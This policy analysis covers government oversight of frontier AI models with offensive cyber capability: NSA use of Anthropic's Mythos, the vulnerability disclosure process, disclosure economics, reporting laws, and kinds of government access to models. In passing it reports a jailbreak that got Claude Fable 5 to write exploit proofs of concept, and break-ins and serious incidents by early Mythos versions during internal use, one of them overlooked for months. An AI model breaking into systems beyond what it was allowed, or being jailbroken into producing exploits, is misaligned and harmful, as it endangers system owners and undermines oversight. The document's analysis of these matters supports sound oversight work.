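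Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays a third account, from a post by Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, who had quoted Warner in an article. A US official had told Joshi that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming of internal networks, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. This may or may not be the same official who spoke to the Associated Press.

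| Account | What it would show about the model | What it would show about the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Warner: the model broke into almost all the systems within hours | It can carry out whole intrusions, quickly and on many different systems, unless people did much of the work | Their defences failed almost everywhere against an attacker in the model's starting position |
| Official quoted by the Associated Press: the model identified certain flaws within hours | It can find flaws quickly in systems that few outsiders have seen; its skill at exploiting them remains open | They contained flaws that needed fixing, which an attacker might or might not have been able to reach and use |
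| Official quoted by Joshi: Warner misunderstood, and a red team was testing internal networks | Very little, without knowing what the red team contributed | Little about the outer defences, if the testers started from inside |

The accounts may all be partly true. A red team could have found flaws in nearly every system within hours and then spent days exploiting a few of them. Warner's version is the least reliable on the details, because he was repeating what someone had told him and an official has disputed his understanding of it. But the officials were anonymous and had an obvious interest in making classified networks sound safer than Warner had. Joshi wrote that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats to his article.

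An analyst judging between the versions would need to know what access and information Mythos had at the start of the test. Classified networks are usually separate from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to find a way in. A red team may start with an account on the network, a map of it, or the source code of the programs that run there. If the testers gave Mythos all of these, even an impressive result would be weak evidence of what a foreign service could do with the same model from outside.

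The state of the networks matters as well. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) points to old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. Few outsiders may have reviewed such software, and a weaker model might have found many of the same flaws. In a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". The signatories therefore had reason to play down what set the models apart. A fair test would have Mythos, an older model, and a red team with no model attack the same systems from the same starting point. If all three got in within hours, the exercise would mainly have shown that the networks were poorly secured.

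Only the government could run that comparison, and perhaps the NSA already has. Its red teams presumably keep records of how long their earlier attacks on these networks took, so the agency could estimate how much time the model saved. That estimate would measure the model's operational value better than anything Anthropic has published. Anthropic may not know how much time was saved. Finley's source said the company had teamed up with the intelligence agencies, while Straight Arrow describes the NSA using the model on its own networks, and there is no public record of whether anyone from the company saw the results.

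### Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA

In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The newspaper cited two anonymous people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The engineers also help the agency adapt the model for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

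Retellings of the report differ on how far this work has gone. The headline in Tom's Hardware says the NSA is already using the model in offensive operations. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the agency is only exploring such use, after trying the model on its own systems and then on Microsoft's. The more cautious version fits the rest of the evidence better, because the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations or only setting up and adapting the model. In April, Mills could not establish how the NSA was using the model. It is also unclear whether adapting it means writing new prompts and scaffolds or retraining its weights. Outsiders also do not know what the engineers may tell their colleagues at Anthropic.

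The two groups have good reason to work in the same room. The NSA can't send Anthropic a description of a classified target, and Anthropic is unlikely to share its training methods. Some of what each side knows is also hard to write down. Mythos Preview, for example, repeatedly stopped working on the cipher AES until a researcher prompted it to continue. An NSA operator unfamiliar with this tendency might try the model on the software in a target's router, make no progress in an afternoon and conclude that the model wasn't good enough. An Anthropic engineer would know to keep prompting the model but not that the router mattered, so together they could find out whether the model can do the job.

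At present, joint work may be the only way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. That could change if the NSA's hackers find prompting as easy as Anthropic's engineers without security training did. But the NSA could not retrain the model itself as long as Anthropic alone holds the weights.

Anthropic might not learn much even from joint work. Secrecy rules presumably prevent the engineers from telling colleagues who lack clearance how the model performed against a foreign network. A handful of employees could then know what Mythos does in real operations while the people who write Anthropic's risk reports do not. The NSA, for its part, would be relying on Anthropic's employees to help it judge Anthropic's own product.

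### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency that discovers a software flaw can keep it secret and use it to break into foreign systems, or report it so the maker can protect everyone, including Americans who use the same software. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, Rudd named signals intelligence and cybersecurity as the NSA's two core missions. A zero-day in widely used software brings them into conflict. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One in April to expect "a real equity conversation" (an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision), because the country would have to defend its own infrastructure against anything it exploited abroad.

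The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, in part because it found and exploited zero-days. They add that the NSA considered some flaws so dangerous that it wanted to disclose them to the software's makers.

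The White House published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw not yet known to the public submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA serves as the secretariat and notifies the other members, which include the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and Commerce. Any member with a stake can object, and a board of their representatives settles disagreements, by a vote if necessary. The members consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw and how likely someone else is to find it. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy,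 and the board reconsiders every year each flaw it has kept secret.

Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. Before the charter existed, the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, known as EternalBlue. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many machines did not have it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

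AI models make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw the government is keeping secret. If the chance of this in a given year is *r*, the flaw stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*. For illustration, if *r* were 5%, the government could expect about 86% of its flaws to still be secret after three years, compared with 12.5% if *r* were 50%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws, so an estimate of *r* based on older data is probably too low.

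A developer may have the best evidence for a new estimate of how likely others are to find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. If the developer's model finds the flaw once in every thousand runs, other customers with a moderate budget are likely to find it too. The agency could ask the developer how often the model finds it, but the question would reveal the flaw. It would do better to run the model itself, on a network the developer can't see. That requires access to the actual model, and a briefing on its general abilities is a poor substitute.

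Anthropic may be disabling some of the NSA's stockpiled exploits without knowing it. When the company reports a flaw and the maintainers fix it, any NSA exploit that depends on the flaw stops working on updated machines. The NSA could ask Anthropic to leave a flaw alone, but the request would reveal that the agency knew about it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has ever made such a request.

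Companies do not have to submit the flaws they find to the government's process. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that when a private company controls the model, it becomes contentious who decides whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw. Flaws that Anthropic's engineers and NSA staff find together are a harder case. Under the 2017 charter, non-disclosure and other agreements with private partners can limit the government's choice about disclosure. It is not publicly known whether the NSA and Anthropic have such an agreement.

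The process also handles flaws one at a time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, but did not report how many the government kept secret. Anthropic reported that a single model found thousands of potential flaws. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming increase. The government has started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises about the programme overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

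Agencies may have more reason to disclose flaws now that a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret and a model can find them another one. Whether they should disclose nearly everything depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has only a few that matter, each disclosure makes it noticeably safer, and rivals will probably find the ones an agency keeps. If it has thousands, two searchers are less likely to find the same one, and fixing one more makes little difference. Disclosure can also do harm when repairs are slow, because it turns a zero-day into an N-day that attackers can use on unpatched machines. Large-scale searches with models could help settle how common serious flaws are, and the developers have run many of those searches.

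Early evidence suggests that AI models can rediscover many flaws. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), although a search is easier once someone has published where the flaw lies. The Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new flaws using Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without the developer watching. If a foreign intelligence service used such a model to find a flaw that the NSA was keeping secret, no developer would have a record of it, but the NSA might learn of it by spying on that service.

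## Why a developer tells the government or stays silent

Unless an agency can test a model itself, most of what it learns about that model comes from the developer. The developer has reason to share what it knows, because agencies are customers and officials who hear about a danger early may be more forgiving later. But it also has a reason to keep quiet, because officials who think a model is dangerous may restrict it.

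Economists have studied the choice to disclose or withhold information since the early 1980s, mostly using sellers and company managers as examples. How much a party can hide depends on whether others can check its claims and whether they know it has information to disclose.

### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyses what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can send without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot check. The sender knows a fact, the receiver has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different actions. The paper proves that the sender cannot credibly reveal the exact fact. At best, the sender can say which of a few ranges the fact falls in, and there can be more ranges when the two sides' interests are closer.

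Suppose a model's offensive cyber capability lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The government wants restrictions exactly as strict as the capability warrants, while the developer wants them one point looser. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. If the government believed exact figures, a developer whose model is at 9 would claim 8, so the government can't believe them.

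The government can believe a developer that says only whether its model is above or below 7. If the developer says "below", the government sets restrictions at 3.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 7. If it says "above", the government sets them at 8.5, the middle of the range from 7 to 10. A developer at exactly 7 would like restrictions at 6, which is midway between 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no preference between the two answers. All other developers do better by answering truthfully. If developers wanted restrictions at least 2.5 points looser than the government does, the government would learn nothing even from this crude message.

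If a developer briefs officials without giving them access to the model or the test records, they have little way to check its claims. The developer still has some reason to be truthful, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important can be a crime, and officials who catch a company exaggerating will trust it less next time. But even a truthful briefing can mislead if it doesn't mention that the company tested the model only briefly.

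### Claims that an agency can check

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers that can prove what they say. Such a seller can't get away with lying but can stay silent. Both found that silence doesn't help the seller.

To see why, suppose that every developer has measured its model and wants to seem weak, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If all of them stayed silent, the government would assume the average, 5, so any developer below 5 would do better to prove its score. The government would then know that the silent developers were between 5 and 10, and would assume 7.5. Developers between 5 and 7.5 would then prove their scores too, and the estimate for the rest would rise to 8.75. This would continue until only a developer at the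 very top had nothing to gain by speaking, and the government could infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument holds only if developers can prove their scores without harming themselves. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia showed that the process stops early if disclosure harms the discloser. If proving a score hurts a developer as much as seeming one point more capable would, developers with scores above 8 stay silent, even though everyone knows they have measured their models.

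Hacking tests also make it much easier to prove that a model can write exploits than that it can't. A developer can prove the ability by handing over an exploit that works, but a poor result may only reflect poor elicitation. If developers want their models to seem weak, unravelling has to begin with the developers of the weakest models proving how weak they are, so it may barely get started.

### When silence might mean ignorance

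Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that everyone knows the silent party is informed. In his model, some managers have received information and others have not, and the uninformed ones cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for an uninformed one.

Take 100 developers on the same scale from 0 to 10, all of which want to seem weak, and suppose that half have not measured their models. Those 50 have nothing to disclose, and their models average 5. The other 50 disclose any score below some cut-off *t* and hide any score above it. The number hiding is 5(10 − *t*), and their models average (10 + *t*)/2. The government's best estimate for a silent developer is the average over everyone who is silent:

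[50 × 5 + 5(10 − *t*) × (10 + *t*)/2] ÷ [50 + 5(10 − *t*)]

A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing *t* and receiving this estimate, so the two are equal. This simplifies to *t*² − 40*t* + 200 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 10 is 20 − √200, or about 5.86.

About 29 of the 50 developers that have measured therefore prove their scores, and the other 21 stay silent, so the government can't tell them apart from the 50 that have not measured. A silent developer's model might score 6 or 10, or be unmeasured, but the government estimates 5.86 in every case. That estimate is nearly right for a model that scores 6 and more than four points too low for one that scores 10, so the government learns least about the strongest models.

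The cut-off rises as more developers test their models. If a share *q* of developers have not tested, it is 10/(1 + √*q*), which is about 7.6 when a tenth have not tested and about 9.1 when one in a hundred have not. If every developer has tested, unravelling is complete. An agency that gets developers to test, and can confirm that they did, therefore learns more even if it never forces them to reveal results.

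In practice, a developer that stays silent can believably claim it didn't know. Before Anthropic reviewed its test transcripts in July 2026, an official could not have told from its silence whether the company was hiding break-ins by its models or had never looked for any.

The result reverses if developers want to seem strong, for example to win government contracts. By symmetry, developers that have measured their models prove any score above about 4.14 and stay silent below it. The government gets exact scores for the strongest measured models and lacks them only for the weaker ones. Strength is also easier to prove than weakness. An agency that buys models may therefore learn more about the dangerous ones than an agency that can restrict them does.

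Most frontier developers want both government contracts and freedom from restrictions. Officials who don't know which a company values more can't interpret its silence, and the company may stress its models' attack skills to a military buyer and their safeguards to a regulator. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that addressing two audiences together can make a sender credible to an audience that would not have believed the sender in private. This is an argument for briefing the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department together.

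### The April briefings

By the time it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the US government, including at CISA and CAISI, on how attackers and defenders could use the model. A company official told Defense One that bringing the government in early had been "a priority from the start". By then, Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had ordered agencies to phase out its tools. Anthropic therefore had little government business left to lose by describing a dangerous model, and it could benefit from showing agencies what they would be giving up.

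Restrictions on models also looked unlikely in April. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the administration's approach to AI exports as loudly "hands off" until June.

OpenAI gave its own briefings that month, demonstrating GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser safeguards for vetted defenders, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, the company also briefed state governments and began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI wanted the allies to apply for access. A source said government applicants would go through the same vetting as commercial customers.

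OpenAI's event was close to a sales pitch. A demonstration shows what a model can do on examples the seller picked, but officials who later got access could test it on others. In April both companies acted much as the theory predicts for developers that want to seem strong, so their openness then is weak evidence that they would be equally open when the truth might hurt them.

### The June directive

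On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, while only vetted organisations had access to Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic's foreign employees. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Digital Policy Alert records that the department ended the order on June 30.

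The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets it tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence. Officials have often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but cutting off every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

The information that alarmed the administration seems to have come from another company, Amazon. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) attributes the order to worries about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw.

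Anthropic therefore suffered for releasing a model that a third party reported on, so the directive is a poor example of a government punishing disclosure. It does show that a developer can't rely on silence to keep a model's abilities from the government when customers and partners can test the model. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between parties with opposed interests can reveal the truth even to an unsophisticated listener. In June, however, the government acted before properly hearing the other side.

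Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led that other side and organised the security experts' letter against the directive. Nearly 150 people eventually signed it. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work.

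If the experts are right, the government received accurate information and misread it. Disclosure theory usually assumes that the receiver knows what a proven fact means, but here the two sides disagreed about the meaning. The experts' case is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn such proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. Many of the signatories also presumably use these tools in their work. But government testers could have checked within days whether other models matched Fable 5.

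The directive may also have changed what developers choose to build. Experts told Axios that companies afraid of punishment might remove the abilities defenders rely on. Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic warned in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt all new frontier model releases.

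### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later in June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relies on an anonymous source, calls this the US government's first such request before a launch. The administration was still setting up its voluntary testing framework.

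OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive, and had let the White House preview the model's capabilities. The source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Here the restriction followed from something OpenAI had told or shown officials, which is the outcome a developer should fear under the theory.

OpenAI may still have been better off telling the government. Anthropic's customers lost two models for 18 days without warning. OpenAI could keep serving approved partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. He told staff that a limited release was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. If officials were likely to find out anyway, OpenAI got a milder restriction and some say in the terms by being candid.

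### The encryption disclosures

The disclosures that hurt developers most were about encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break it. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

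Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies paused the work when the administration asked (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said Google's research effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

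An expert who has the method can check a mathematical weakness. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid after the NSA had briefed the agency. The claim that more computing might break encryption is closer to cheap talk, because it is a forecast and testing it would mean paying for the computing. Officials had some reason to believe the claim, since it invited restrictions on the companies that made it, but a company hoping to impress the government might also exaggerate.

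The companies told the NSA because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own systems' encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they needed the government's authority to get others to hurry. Each company may also have suspected that a rival was close to the same result and might report it first, which would have made staying silent less valuable.

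Being candid with the government had drawbacks for the companies. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA is also considering tighter rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limit what commercial customers can do, and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

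Altman has publicly accepted the government's authority over such research. His company and Anthropic were less accommodating in a joint statement. They said that trying to break a cipher is best practice in cryptography, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Whether developers became more guarded

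Restrictions followed disclosure both for GPT-5.6 and for encryption. Nothing on the public record suggests that officials meant to punish the companies for speaking up, and the stated reason each time was what the models could do. But if disclosure predictably leads to a delay, a developer has a reason to say less, whatever the officials intended.

In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that the best American companies might become wary of showing off their most capable models, but it gave no example of a company that had. The encryption disclosures are evidence against this idea, at least for dealings with the NSA. According to VandeHei's dating, the companies brought some of their most alarming results to the government during or after the summer when it shut down two models and delayed a third.

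But outsiders can count only the disclosures that became public. A company that decided in July to keep a result to itself would have left no public record of it, so the public has the same trouble interpreting silence as the government does in Dye's theory.

The companies' public disclosures have changed more visibly. Anthropic described its July attacks on HAWK and a weakened AES in detail, but in December it and OpenAI withheld their methods. The difference in risk is enough to explain this without any fear of the government, since the July attacks threatened no system in use and the December weaknesses affect encryption that protects the internet. According to Caputo and colleagues, Anthropic was still announcing cryptographic results from unreleased models on November 30, when it reported a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards that independent cryptographers judged impractical.

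### Reporting duties in law

All these disclosures were voluntary, as far as the public record shows. The pact that President Trump and AI executives agreed to in September was also voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits. When the encryption news broke, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton reminded the companies of their commitment to act responsibly. A legal duty to report would give developers less choice about what to disclose, and California, New York and the European Union have each adopted some version of one.

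California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report on each new model they release. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. By default, they also send the office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

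Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act borrows much of California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to meet binding obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Companies that sign the code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to test for four kinds of systemic risk, including offensive cyber capability. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office around the time they put a model on the market. They also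 agree to send a first report within 2 days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within up to 15 days for other serious incidents.

| Rule | What large developers report | Who receives it | Internal-only models | Cyber agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use; published framework and release reports | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Covered by the summaries | No guaranteed access; the state may pass incident reports to the federal government |
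| RAISE Act, New York | Incidents; published framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Covered in part, on California's pattern | No guaranteed access |
| Code of practice, EU | Framework; test results for each model; serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | Mostly outside, unless the developer plans to market the model | No guaranteed access |

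None of these rules requires developers to send test results directly to the NSA, CISA or their European counterparts. California's definitions also leave out much of what a cyber agency would want to know. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes human hackers far more effective may fall outside the definition.

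Most of California's incident categories require an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July probably would not have qualified because they hurt nobody physically, and neither would the discovery of a weakness in encryption. The European code calls for more relevant tests, but a developer does not owe the AI Office a full report on a model until it is ready to sell it, and the models that found the encryption weaknesses were unreleased. The first look that the NSA is considering would cover such a discovery, but it is still only a proposal.

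A duty designed to close the gap would name a cyber agency as a recipient, cover models in internal use, and apply when a model shows a specified ability, even if no one has been harmed. It would also have to require testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a duty to reveal test results can backfire if testing is optional. Without the duty, buyers treat silence as bad news, so the seller tests its product and reveals the results. With the duty, buyers take silence to mean that the seller has no results, so the seller can avoid testing without raising suspicion. The European code deals with this by requiring tests, while California leaves developers more room to decide what to measure and how.

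### Leaks, cost and licensing

One objection to reporting duties is that they would create a collection of documents on what the best models can break, which foreign spies would badly want. The NSA has lost secrets of this kind before, including EternalBlue. But the developers already hold the same information, and VandeHei notes that they secure and police themselves. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much danger a second copy adds.

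Developers could report scores and name the affected software but keep the working methods in-house. In California, reports to the state office are exempt from public records requests, and companies may redact sensitive details from what they publish. However, an agency that never sees the method can't check the claim, and the more a report leaves out for security, the less reason the agency has to believe it. Letting cleared officials inspect the evidence on the company's premises would avoid part of this problem.

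Writing reports costs little for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which already run most of the tests. Delay costs more, but the two months Anthropic reportedly lost came from the pause, and a duty to report need not include one. Clearance rules would create another problem, because some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, according to one of Reuters' sources.

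Companies have most reason to take seriously the objection that a duty to report becomes a de facto licensing system. Once officials know what a model can do, they can ask the company to hold it back, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill will find it hard to refuse. Both the limit on GPT-5.6 and the encryption pause began as requests. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that restrictions on encryption research would fail because foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

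Soghoian's argument is much weaker against reporting research results than against stopping the research. If foreign companies are going to find the same weaknesses, defenders have even more need to hear about them early. The government has also been imposing restrictions without a general reporting law. Just Security warned that unless the administration considers broader safety rules, it may be able to use only one-off private directives, which leave the industry uncertain.

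A law can require developers to report without giving the government control over releases, at least on paper. SB 53 gives no state office the power to approve or block a release, while the EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. American aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

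That bargain is harder to copy for AI because a pilot's mistake is over by the time it is reported, while a model can still break into systems after its developer reports the ability. Officials who knew about the ability and did nothing would have trouble defending themselves after an attack, so developers would have good reason to doubt a promise not to act. A promise to give technical grounds for any restriction, under a published procedure, would be more believable. Anthropic asked for something close to that in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

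## What early access to a model gives a government

An agency with access to a model can check the developer's claims for itself. How much it learns depends on the kind of access and when it begins. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to all AI models, but he did not explain what he meant by access. DiMolfetta points out that the NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a version inside a government system, or receive one to test the security of classified networks.

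### Kinds of access

| Kind of access | What an agency can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | What the developer believes the model can do | Whatever the developer missed or left out |
| Use with safeguards on | How the model does on the agency's own tasks; what an ordinary customer could get from it | What it could do if it did not refuse |
| Use with safeguards off | How well it attacks software with the agency's own prompts and tools | How much further training would add |
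| Right to fine-tune | How good it becomes after specialised training | How hard the developer tested it; what other users do with it |
| Copy on a classified network | How it performs on secret systems and real targets | The same, and how newer versions compare |
| Developer's logs and staff | How hard the developer tested it; what attackers try; how to get more out of it | What nobody has looked for |

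An agency can have several of these kinds of access at once, and one kind doesn't always include those above it. A classified copy may still refuse requests, and an agency can get help from a developer's engineers without holding the model itself.

Refusals can make a test almost useless for measuring ability. Suppose an agency sets a model 100 exploit-writing tasks, and the model refuses 90 and completes 2 of the other 10. The agency knows only that the model could complete somewhere between 2 and 92 of them. It can't assume that the model would fail most of the refused tasks, because safeguards are meant to block the most dangerous requests, which may include the ones the model is best at. With the safeguards off, the agency can count the successes, although better elicitation might still raise the number.

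Testing a model with its safeguards on is more useful for judging what criminals can do with it. CISA needs to know what someone with an ordinary account could get out of the model, and testing a version without safeguards can't show that. Amazon could find its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 only because it was working with the safeguarded version.

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. An agency with the right to fine-tune could see how much a model improves after training on real exploits, and get an idea of what a foreign intelligence service could do with the model if it stole the weights. But if the training runs on the developer's computers, the developer can see the examples, so the NSA would have to train the model on a classified network to use its secret exploits.

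Running a copy of the model on a classified network keeps the agency's targets and results hidden from the developer. The developer could still withhold access to the weights by supplying a sealed copy that government staff can run but not inspect or retrain. The copy also goes out of date as the developer trains better models, and the agency has to find the computing power to run it.

Access through a company's service can end suddenly. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the government's own dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command is trying not to depend on any one supplier and is building systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor or country, even a Chinese open-source one. An agency that downloads a model can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it and install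 it on a classified network without asking anyone, but it still has no access to the developer's logs and staff.

Those logs and staff are the best evidence of how hard a company tested its model, and an agency that has only the model can't judge that at all. Even with the logs, problems can be missed, since Anthropic overlooked the transcript of one break-in for months.

### When access begins

An agency could get a model before the developer's own staff start using it, before outside partners get it, or later. The earliest access would let it judge the risks of internal use. Nearly all the serious incidents Anthropic recorded in its staff's use of Mythos Preview involved early versions, so an agency that saw only the finished model would have missed most of that behaviour. But a model can improve a lot between an early test and its release, so a reassuring early result may no longer hold.

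Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to a model up to 30 days before partners get it. If that rule had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model on March 8, which was 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. CISA would have had it about three months earlier than it did if the rest of the government had shared it with CISA.

Thirty days of early access is enough for a serious search but may not leave time to check the results. Mythos Preview found its attack on weakened AES in about a week, but Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check it. An agency could find something alarming in the first week and still not know by the end of the month whether it was real.

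An agency that gets a model when the partners do has no head start in repairing its own networks. If it gets the model later, as CISA did, it has to defend those networks while others already know where some of the flaws are.

### The Commerce Department's agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute was developing tests and voluntary safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The agreements left the companies free to decide what to do about the findings.

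On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the official notice from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The older partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directions. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

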